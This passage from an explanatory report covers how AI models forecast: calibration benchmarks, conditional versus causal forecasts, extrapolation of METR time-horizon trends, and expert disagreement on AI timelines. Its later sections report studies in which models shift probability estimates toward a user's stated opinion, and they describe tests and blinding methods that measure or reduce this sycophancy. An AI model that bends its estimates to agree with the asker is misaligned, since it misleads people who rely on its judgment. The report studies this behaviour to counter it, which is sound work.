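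The two tests differ in how much information the models had. On KalshiBench they had no news about close questions (40% of the answers were yes), yet they still made confident forecasts. In the city game they had a detailed report and were asked about events that almost never occurred, but they weren't confident enough. A forecaster whose confidence changes too little between hard and easy questions will be overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones. Moving every forecast towards 50% would reduce the overconfidence but make the underconfidence worse. The minister's question, put to an assistant that hasn't searched, is more like a KalshiBench question, so overconfidence is more likely.

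### "If X, then Y" and "X causes Y"

The minister has to choose a contract, and the contract might itself affect how much work AI takes over. The minister would naturally ask, "If we sign for ten years, how likely is it that AI will do most of the claims work?" This is a request for a conditional forecast, the probability of an event given that some other event or choice occurs, and even a correct answer can mislead.

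In an invented example, 100 departments face the same choice. Half have old software, and 10% of those will automate most of their claims work. The other half have modern software, and 50% of those will. The contract doesn't change either rate, but departments with old software tend to sign long contracts.

| Software | Contract | Departments | Automate most claims work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Long | 40 | 4 |
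| Old | Short | 10 | 1 |
| Modern | Long | 10 | 5 |
| Modern | Short | 40 | 20 |

Of the 50 departments with long contracts, 9 (18%) automate, compared with 21 (42%) of the 50 with short contracts. Both conditional forecasts are right, but a minister would be wrong to conclude that contract length causes the difference, because 30 of the 100 departments would still automate if all of them signed long contracts. Statisticians write the 18% as P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X happens, and the 30% as P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if somebody makes X happen. The minister needs the second probability to decide on contract length.

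Comparing departments with the same software would remove the error here. Alexander reports that forecasting experts have suggested AI systems could do this on a large scale, by forecasting every combination of the factors that might matter. At least one company is trying something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. Such a study is difficult to do with real events, because a department signs only one contract and nobody sees what the other would have led to.

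A computer game can be replayed from the same point with one thing changed, so forecasts of the change's effects can be scored. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) did this in *ForecastBench-Sim*, an earlier paper from June with the same title, using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They saved games at turn 60, made a change, such as to a civilisation's form of government, and played on. As a check, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with "if" wording but no real change, and its Brier score was 0.165, close to its normal 0.169. With the real change of government, its forecasts got much worse and the score rose to 0.360, so the model was reacting to more than the wording. The June paper presents these trials as demonstrations, not as a full test.

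In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) altered saved games from the strategy game Freeciv in 11 ways, such as by changing a treasury or a civilisation's attitude to its neighbours, and asked 11 models how the results would differ. A model that predicted no effect would score 0, and one that predicted every effect exactly would score 1. Nine of the eleven scored below −0.3. Most did better than chance at predicting the direction of an effect, but they badly misjudged its size. They also changed their forecasts as much after trivial edits as after real ones, so much of their error came from overreacting. A model given a manual of the game's rules and extra tools scored +0.13.

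The November paper *ForecastBench-Sim* tested ordinary conditional forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv. Each of the 24 models made a forecast, learned one true fact about the game's future, and forecast again. When the fact mattered, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. No model beat a rule that ignored the fact and used the base rate from other games.

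Models did better at causal questions about epidemics. Lee and colleagues asked how many people in a simulated region would catch a disease after a vaccination campaign, and all 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But the models had the vaccine's exact effectiveness, and epidemics follow textbook equations. An assistant has nothing comparable for a staffing contract. Its view on whether a long contract would speed up or slow down automation may be worth hearing, but its estimate of the size of the effect deserves little trust.

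There is less evidence from real events. Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems were then significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better measure.

### Years ahead, and AI itself

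ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but it only began in 2024, and Good Judgment points out that the questions with known outcomes are mostly short-term. FutureEval's questions resolve within months. Neither can yet show how well any AI system forecasts three years ahead.

Simulations can test forecasts over longer periods. In the June Freeciv tests, errors in forecasting quantities such as the number of cities grew almost fivefold as the horizon lengthened from 30 turns to 210. In the November tests, when the models gave a quantity a 25% chance of exceeding some level 150 turns later, it did so 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues then gave models old American measles records and asked them to forecast cases 20 weeks later. When the models gave cases a 25% chance of exceeding some level, they did so 82% of the time. In both settings, the models didn't allow enough for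 rapid growth.

People have mostly underestimated AI progress, and AI forecasters seem to do the same. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Some experts told him that AI progress is not a special case, but this miss follows many earlier underestimates. AI systems also use the same surveys and trend lines as human forecasters, so agreement between them about AI adds little evidence.

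An assistant that has searched for current evidence can probably match a careful human forecaster on questions about the end of 2029, but nobody has yet shown that either is accurate that far ahead.

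## From a vague question to a probability

The minister's question still needs a resolution criterion that somebody could check in 2030, and the assistant can't write a useful one until it knows what the minister is deciding.

### The decision and the event

The question doesn't mention the staffing contract, although the contract is why the answer matters. If a good enough AI system goes on sale in 2029, a ten-year contract would leave the department paying for about seven more years of work it could have bought elsewhere. A minister writing a speech or deciding how to train new clerks might ask the same question but need a forecast of something else. An assistant that hasn't heard about the contract should ask what the minister is deciding. If the minister wants an answer at once, the assistant should say which decision it has assumed.

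The relevant question for the contract is whether the department could buy such a system. A forecast of whether the department will be using one would partly be a forecast of what the minister signs. The assistant can therefore forecast whether, by 31 December 2029, an independent audit will find that an AI system on sale handles 80% of standard claims with no more errors than clerks.

| The minister's words | The resolution criterion | What the change settles |
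|---|---|---|
| "AI" | A system on sale | A laboratory demonstration doesn't count |
| "do" | No more errors than clerks | Speed alone doesn't count |
| "most of" | 80% | The auditor counts claims, not staff hours |
| "my department's claims work" | Standard claims | Appeals and unusual cases don't count |
| (nothing) | An independent audit | The supplier can't mark its own work |

The department should also settle its definition of a standard claim now. Otherwise, it could move awkward claims into another category and count the event as having happened when it hadn't.

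An ambiguity in a question's wording can double the forecast. Alexander wanted to know whether a new project to end respiratory infections would succeed and, to make that specific, asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. An AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch put the chance at 7%, and one from Preseen put it at 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one interprets the ambiguous wording.

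FutureSearch gave a low number partly because the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real fall might be hard to prove. The audit requirement has the same effect in the minister's case, because the answer is no if a good system exists in 2029 but nobody has audited it. This rule is reasonable for a department that wouldn't buy an unaudited system, but the minister should know that a "no" could result from slow auditing or weak AI.

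### Extrapolating a trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time.

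Suppose that the tasks AI can do as reliably as a clerk must become twenty times as long before it can take a standard claim from the first letter to the decision. That requires log₂(20), or about 4.3, doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI gets there in 17 months, in May 2028. If each takes eight months, AI gets there in 35 months, about two months before the deadline. If each takes longer than about eight and a half months, AI misses the deadline.

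Four months is close to the recent pace. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. But the estimate depends on which years it covers. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

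*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the faster pace partly to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and expects growth to slow once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. The slowdown hadn't clearly happened by November 2026, when METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Eight months is therefore a cautious figure that assumes even slower growth than the old trend.

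The twentyfold figure is shakier than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applied to the claims example, an error of that size gives these waits:

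| Growth still needed | Doublings | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 8 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.2 | 13 months | 25 months |
| 20-fold | 4.3 | 17 months | 35 months |
| 46-fold | 5.5 | 22 months | 44 months |

Only the last figure misses the deadline, which is a little under 37 months away. Missing it requires both a slow pace and a bad starting estimate.

Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Growth from 2 minutes to 40 minutes would therefore be much easier than growth from 30 minutes to 10 hours, though both are twentyfold increases.

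The starting length should also come from real claims work, because benchmark tasks are tidier. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark estimates and OpenAI's internal experience, which equals about five doublings, or 20 months even at the fast pace. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. An assistant that took its starting length from METR's chart would be too optimistic about the claims office, and might also be using too short a doubling time.

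A forecast also depends on how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can do the whole job. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a huge weakness of their own forecasts of automated programming, and doubt whether any finite length would be enough. Their group, the AI Futures Project, had already shown how much such choices matter. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and the required length from three years to one. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Cutting the required length to a third removes 1.6 doublings, which accounts for only six or seven months of that shift at the new pace.

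Standard claims suit this kind of extrapolation better than most office work does, because an auditor can check an AI's decisions against the rules and past cases. AI has improved most on tasks whose results can be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. A forecast about appeals, where officials weigh people's credibility, would need a lower probability than the trend implies.

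For standard claims, 0.9 is a reasonable probability that AI will be capable enough by the deadline. At both speeds, the trend reaches the required capability in time, and the remaining 0.1 allows for a long slowdown or a badly chosen starting point. Others might say 0.8 or 0.95, depending on how much they trust the trend.

### From capability to a product

A capable model still isn't an audited product. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, separates new methods and capabilities, products, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of people and organisations around them. The minister's event sits at the second of these stages. A supplier has to connect a model to claims software, satisfy the law on automated decisions, put the system on sale and get it through an audit. Suppose the assistant gives that a probability of 0.5, if AI is capable by the deadline. Then

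P(event) = P(capable) × P(audited product, if capable) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The second factor is harder to estimate, so it needs a wider range. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that technical progress is more predictable than its social effects. Their example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay predicting what AI would be like by 2026. They found its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but its predictions about society mostly wrong, even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. If the plausible range is 0.8 to 0.95 for capability and 0.35 to 0.65 for the product, the combined probability ranges from 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 to 0.95 × 0.65 ≈ 0.62.

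Changing one factor at a time shows how much each affects the answer. With the product at 0.5, varying capability across its whole range changes the answer only from 0.40 to 0.48. With capability at 0.9, varying the product across its range changes the answer from 0.32 to 0.59. An assistant with ten minutes for research should therefore spend most of them on suppliers, pilots and the law, even though the minister's doubts seem to be about the technology.

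Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer if the second isn't conditional on the first. Suppose an industry analyst gives a 0.5 probability that an audited product will be on sale by the deadline, and has already allowed for the possibility that AI isn't good enough. Then the answer is 0.5, and multiplying by 0.9 would count that possibility twice.

Timing can also link the factors. If AI becomes capable in May 2028, suppliers have more than a year and a half to build a product and get it audited, but if it becomes capable two months before the deadline, they have almost no chance. Suppose the probability of a product is 0.6 after early success and 0.1 after late success, and early success is four times as likely as late. Weighted by those odds, the average is 0.5, as before. Now suppose news arrives that progress has slowed, so that any success will be late. An assistant that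 lowered only the probability of capability, to 0.8, would answer 0.40. It should also lower the probability of a product to 0.1, and answer 0.08.

Long chains of conditions make these errors worse. If an event needs four things to happen and each has a 60% chance, multiplying gives 13%. That figure is right only if the four are independent. If they all depend on how quickly AI improves, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the true chance could be several times higher.

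The chain may also leave out other routes to the event. A supplier might break each claim into short steps and join them with ordinary software, so that no AI has to do a long task, or the government might simplify the rules. If one of these had a one in five chance of making the event happen in the cases where AI otherwise fell short, it would add 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the minister's estimate. That is a very small addition, but other routes would matter much more if the main one looked unlikely.

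FutureSearch's forecast about colds may have this problem. It rested on a chain of requirements (biology, the project's schedule, public take-up and measurement), and FutureSearch called halving colds an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". But AI might well speed up medicine before 2040, and the explanation doesn't show how much of the 7% comes from that possibility.

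### Searching for current evidence

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the probability of an event as P(Z = 1 | Iₜ), where Z is 1 if the event happens and Iₜ is the information available before the forecaster answers at time t. The usual worry in tests on past events is that the model has access to information from after t, including the outcome, but when a minister asks about 2029, the worry is that the model's information is too old.

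A language model's own knowledge ends at its training cutoff, roughly the date of the newest material it learned from, and people use models long after that. If the assistant remembers a year-old measurement of task length and treats it as current, its forecast of when AI will be ready for claims work will be a year late, whatever the doubling time. At the faster pace, it will predict 29 months instead of 17. At the slower pace, it will predict 47 months instead of 35, which is enough to change the forecast from a narrow success to a clear miss.

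The assistant can partly correct for this without searching by working out how old its figure is and extending the trend to the present. But it can't know from memory whether the trend continued, so it should search if it can.

Forecasts by experts go out of date even faster. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the people behind the AI 2027 scenario and their best-known critics. All of them thought "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three signatories from AI 2027 gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. An assistant whose knowledge ended soon afterwards could cite this statement to tell a minister that even the famous optimists expected to wait until the 2030s, even if those forecasts had since changed.

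By November 2026, that answer was badly wrong. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The two definitions aren't identical, but they are close enough that the old answer would mislead anyone who relied on it. Even a model a few months out of date would have missed the change, because in August the group still forecast a much later arrival.

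To avoid this, the assistant should start with today's date and search for each measure or forecaster by name, along with the current month. If it searches for the newest models it remembers, it will mostly find pages from the period it remembers. It should also check how old the data is, since a new article can repeat an old number, and look for corrections. According to Metavert, METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and later corrected it to about 12. As of October 2026, METR's list also had no horizons for several newer models, so the newest model on a chart could be well behind the best model on sale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

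For the claims forecast, the most useful sources may have little to do with AI research. A tender from another country's benefits agency, an auditor's report on a failed pilot or a new law on automated decisions could each change the factor of 0.5. Language models also have their clearest advantage in reading such documents. Xu and colleagues note that policy announcements and company filings can change an outlook before the figures show any effect. They found less evidence that language models are good at continuing a series of numbers. In one study they cite, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. An assistant should therefore read the news itself but use a calculator or a statistical program for the trend.

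### Reporting a divided field

If a leader asks about AI in general, a thorough search will find experts whose forecasts differ by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project is at the early end. Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

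Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By their account, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-caused speed-up of that size by November.

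They then used several methods to forecast the superhuman researcher, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own figures, so they could all be wrong together despite their apparent agreement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

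Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil traced most of their disagreement to the idea of a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI systems find ways to do AI research much more efficiently on existing computer chips, the better systems find further improvements, and the loop continues long enough to compress many years of progress into months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

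Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shows that this idea has two parts. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage could slow progress later, even though it hasn't yet.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, even if AI discovers drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a quicker way to test the drugs. They also doubt that AI can do open-ended research yet, because expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their first trials.

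Narayanan (2026) accepts in *What will be left for us to work on?* that this way of thinking would need revising after a sudden break, such as AI improving itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone will put everyone out of work at once.

Averaging these views would not give a useful forecast, because 2027 and 2040 are dates for different events and neither side predicts the year halfway between them. The average would also leave out Kapoor and colleagues, who give no date, and the reader would not know they were missing.

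Kokotajlo and Erdil did both estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel puts Kokotajlo's estimate above 50% and Erdil's at around 20%. Disagreement over one assumption could account for the whole gap. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose both think such AI has a 90% chance of arriving before 2029 if the software loop takes off, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Someone who gives the loop a 60% chance of taking off gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%, while someone who gives it 15% gets about 18%.

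The average is 37%. A leader who must act on a single number can use it, but one who hears only "37%" might think the experts roughly agree on a middling chance. The answer is more useful if the advisor adds that the figure would be about 90% if AI can speed up its own research on existing chips, about 5% if it can't, and that experts disagree about which is true. The leader then knows what evidence to look for and can revise the number as that evidence comes in.

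The assistant should also check whether the disagreement affects the decision. For the claims contract, the software loop hardly matters. Even if it made capability certain, the estimate would rise only from 0.45 to 0.5, unless very advanced AI also sped up suppliers and auditors. The argument about institutions matters more because it could change the 0.5 itself. None of these experts would support the minister's view that AI is hype. Even Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

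### When the asker can change the outcome

The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Most readers have little influence over whether that assumption holds. But the head of an AI laboratory could order a slowdown and a government could require one, so a single probability is the wrong kind of answer for them.

Suppose the head of a leading AI laboratory asks an adviser whether superhuman AI researchers will arrive by the end of 2027. The adviser thinks the chance is 70% if the leading laboratories carry on and 10% if they all pause, and that there is a 25% chance they will pause. The overall probability is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 55%. This figure doesn't apply to either choice, and it includes the adviser's guess about what the laboratory head will do. If the laboratory head finds 55% reassuring and carries on, the figure that applies is closer to 70%.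 The adviser should give the 70% and the 10%, and leave out the guess.

The condition must also specify who acts. A pause by one laboratory might barely reduce the 70%, because its competitors would continue. A government that can impose a pause on every laboratory in its territory needs a different forecast.

As with contract length, the figures should describe the effect of a pause. Laboratories might pause because they had seen alarming signs that superhuman AI was close. Its early arrival could therefore look likely in futures with a pause, even if pausing made it much less likely. Alexander points out that a prediction market bet can't capture the causal question, but a person can ask an AI forecaster to answer it. Here too, the leader should trust the direction of the answer more than the exact gap between 70% and 10%.

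Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome, and Xu and colleagues list this feedback among the problems researchers still have to solve. A minister might encourage suppliers to invest by announcing that AI will handle most claims by 2029, or discourage them by calling it hype.

In the claims case, the choice between the two contracts should have little effect on the 45%, because suppliers can sell to many other departments and countries. But that estimate applies only if the department waits for the market. If it ran a pilot with a supplier, or offered to pay for the independent audit, the chance of an audited product would rise above 50%. The assistant should mention this, since the minister asked only for a prediction and may not have considered that the department could influence the result.

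## Keeping the estimate independent of the asker's view

The estimate of 0.45 doesn't account for the minister's opinion that AI is hype. The minister may have good reasons for that opinion, so the assistant shouldn't ignore it, but it shouldn't lower the number just to agree. Bayes' rule shows how large the change should be.

### What the minister's opinion is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so a probability of 0.45 gives odds of 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818. The rule is

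odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event won't. Suppose 40% of ministers would call AI hype if an audited claims system were going to arrive by the end of 2029, and 50% would if one weren't. The figures are close because most ministers can't know what suppliers will be selling in 2029. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The odds fall to 0.818 × 0.8 = 0.655, and the probability falls to 0.655 / 1.655, or about 0.40.

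If the assistant answered 0.15 instead, the odds would be 0.176, and it would be treating the remark as evidence of about 4.6 to 1 against the event. That would be justified only if about 11% of ministers called AI hype when a system was on its way, compared with 50% when it wasn't. The remark would justify only five points of the 30-point drop, and the other 25 would be sycophancy.

Some askers know things that the assistant can't find out. If the minister has read confidential bids in which no supplier would promise to match a clerk's accuracy, the likelihood ratio might be 0.4, and the estimate would fall to 25%. If the head of an AI laboratory has watched an unreleased model clear a backlog of real claims, the ratio might be 3, and the estimate would rise to 71%. A laboratory head's statement that AI will soon do this work is much weaker evidence, because someone with a product to sell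 would probably say so whether or not it was true.

The assistant should also check whether it has already counted the asker's reasons. If the minister's doubts come from two failed pilots, and the assistant read about both pilots before it reached 0.45, the remark adds no new evidence, so the ratio is 1.

The advisor should give the minister both estimates, 45% based on the outside evidence and about 40% after taking the minister's own doubts into account. A minister who heard only "40%" might think it was an independent estimate and lower it again for the same doubts.

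### Tests on forecasts

Researchers who measure sycophancy have to separate it from this kind of legitimate learning. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the same probability under three conditions: no opinion in the prompt, a named stranger's belief that the outcome would occur, and the same belief stated by the user ("I believe"). If the estimate moves further towards the user's belief than the stranger's, the difference is hard to justify as learning, because neither person gave reasons.

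They measured the movement in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale Bayes' rule becomes addition, so a given piece of evidence moves every estimate by the same amount. A likelihood ratio of 0.8 shifts an estimate by −0.22, while a fall from 45% to 15% is a shift of −1.53.

| Model | Shift towards a stranger's belief | Further shift when the belief is the user's | What the further shift alone would do to 45% |
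|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 43% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 20% |

The last column is only an illustration. It assumes that a sceptical user would lower a model's estimate as much as a believing user raised it.

GPT-4o mini and the Llama models have different faults. GPT-4o mini changed its answers a good deal in response to anyone's opinion, and hardly any more when the opinion was the user's. The two Llama models barely reacted to strangers' opinions but changed their answers a lot in response to the user's. The extra change for the user's opinion may understate sycophancy, because a prompt that mentions one stranger's belief and no dissent hints that the user shares it. All six models are small or old, and the figures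 pool three tasks, only one of which involved forecasting. In that task, the models read part of a conversation, such as a negotiation, and predicted how it would end. In the others, they judged whether an action was moral or culturally acceptable.

*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2025) compared how a user's suggested answer affects forecasts and factual questions. The tests used 800 unfinished conversations, whose outcomes the models had to forecast, and 3,900 questions of knowledge and reasoning. A wrong suggestion cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 45 percentage points on the conversations and 16 on the other questions. For Mixtral 8x22B, the losses were 38 and 7 points. The researchers suspect that models defer more to a user's suggestion when the outcome is itself uncertain, as it is in the minister's case.

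The user's stated confidence also had too little effect on the models' answers. Qwen2 72B's accuracy fell by 20 points when users said they were about 80% sure of a wrong forecast, and by 17 points when they said they were about 20% sure.

Sicilia and colleagues also tested estimates of how likely each answer was to be right, and found that these were usually at least as accurate when users made suggestions as when they didn't. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if wrong suggestions make a model wrong most of the time, its errors become easier to predict. The researchers also refitted the estimates for each mix of right and wrong users, which an assistant talking to one minister can't do.

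The minister also would not learn from the assistant's reasoning that their own view had influenced the estimate. Only 1.5% of the explanations that Sicilia and colleagues examined mentioned relying on the user's suggestion.

### Tests on facts and opinions

Newer and larger tests cover current models, but they don't use forecasts. For *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) wrote 349 propositions about subjects such as history, nutrition, morality and politics. Two AI models wrote roughly 32 realistic messages on each, from users who ranged from sceptical to convinced. The same two models judged how strongly each user seemed to believe the proposition and how strongly each reply supported it. The score is the slope of the reply's support against the user's belief, both in log odds, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means that the reply's support shifts a fifth as far as the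 user's belief does.

The table gives scores for six of the 18 models. The last two columns apply these scores to the 45% estimate, for a minister who sounds 10% sure that the event will happen.

| Model | Score in conversation | Score under instructions | 45% in conversation | 45% under instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 | 44% | 35% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 | 42% | 36% |
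| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 | 41% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 | 38% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 | 37% | 16% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 | 31% | 15% |

In an instruction, the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted. The minister might write, "Draft a memo recommending the ten-year contract, since AI won't be doing this work." Every model gave way to the user's claim more in such tasks than in conversation. This is sometimes harmless, as when a student wants talking points for a debate, so Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where a false assumption would matter, such as a doctor's request for a report in favour of discharging a patient. A model can do the task and still correct the assumption. For example, when a user asked for signs that overstated a health claim, Claude Fable 5 wrote the signs with the correct figure.

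The right score on this test is close to zero, because users are unlikely to know anything new about the propositions it covers. On the minister's question, the right score would be about 10, which means lowering an estimate of 45% to 40%. The ranking of the models is also more trustworthy than their scores, because in conversation every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on messages written by one of the two AI writers than on messages written by the other.

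*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested something closer to the minister's "yes or no". It required one-word answers, with no room for reasoning, and added a sentence such as "It is certainly the case" or its opposite. Six models judged moral disputes from Reddit, chose the better of two written answers, and answered debate questions. On the moral disputes, Mistral Large 3 gave an answer on average about 3.3 times as often when the user leaned towards it as when the user leaned against it (a score of 0.52, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio was about 1.3 (a score of 0.13). Models generally shifted more towards the user's view when the user sounded more certain.

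Much of a model's tendency to agree with the asker may have little to do with pleasing anyone. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes tests in which four frontier models answered factual multiple-choice questions after seeing a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. They followed it far more often when it came from an apparently reliable source, and they usually sided with that source when it contradicted the user. The results changed little when the models expected only a private grader, rather than the user, to see the answer.

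If a model defers because it gives too much weight to whatever it reads, making it defer less could also make it learn less. To test this, Shapira and colleagues included questions that the models had first got wrong and suggested the right answer. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 accepted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When it came from a trustworthy source, Opus 5 accepted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it hardly distinguished a user's hunch from a textbook. An assistant like that might rightly disregard "it's hype" but also disregard the confidential bids, which it should take into account.

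### Getting an estimate before the opinion can affect it

The minister's message mixes a question, an opinion and perhaps some evidence. The assistant should first rewrite the question neutrally, leaving out "I think it's hype" but keeping any facts, such as the failed pilots. The resolution criterion already provides most of the neutral wording.

Several experiments suggest that rewording a user's statement as a question helps. Bhalla and Gligorić summarise work by Dubois and colleagues, who found much more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions, and even more when the statements were in the first person. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a similar finding, that sycophancy is higher for statements than for questions, and highest for convictions. But a model that rewords the question in its own reply has still read the user's opinion, which may influence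 its answer.

A stronger safeguard is to send the neutral question to a fresh copy of the model, without the asker's opinion. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this on disputes between the user and another person. The blind copy's prompt used "Person D" and "Person Q" instead of "my side" and "their side". When shown the blind copy's verdict, the GPT model adopted it in 79% of cases and the Qwen model in 85%.

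The other cases still produced significant sycophancy because the models overrode the blind verdict selectively, in the user's favour. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy of themselves, they rarely did, and they often gave the copy too little information. The program around the assistant should therefore obtain the blind estimate automatically and require the assistant to start from that number and name the evidence for any change. A change from 45% to 40% would then need a stated reason, and a change to 15% would need very strong evidence.

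### The mirrored-asker test

Blinding is meant to prevent sycophancy, and the mirrored-asker test measures how much remains. The tester asks the assistant the same question in three versions, two with opposite opinions attached and one with no opinion. Because answers vary from run to run, the tester runs each version many times and compares the averages.

The gap between the averages needn't be zero. Suppose a sceptic's remark has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and an enthusiast's has the reciprocal, 1.25.

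| What the asker adds | Answer if the remark counts only as evidence | A sycophantic assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I think it's hype" | 40% | 15% |
| Nothing | 45% | 45% |
| "I think AI will do all of it" | 51% | 80% |

The justified gap is 0.45 in log odds, and the sycophantic assistant's gap is 3.12, about seven times as large. The version without an opinion shows whether the assistant shifts its estimate as far toward sceptics as toward enthusiasts.

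An assistant that never changes its estimate would also have a small gap. The tester should therefore run another pair in which the askers report opposite facts, such as two failed pilots for one and two successful pilots for the other, and check that the answers clearly differ.

SWAY is the nearest published equivalent, although its questions were about opinions. Bhalla and Gligorić also turned the idea into an instruction, with ten worked examples of considering what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite or nothing at all. On debate questions, this brought most models' scores close to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user sounded certain. They checked whether one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still responded to explicit evidence, and it did. An assistant can use the same method within a single conversation by working out what it would have told an enthusiastic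 minister before it answers a sceptical one.

### When the minister pushes back

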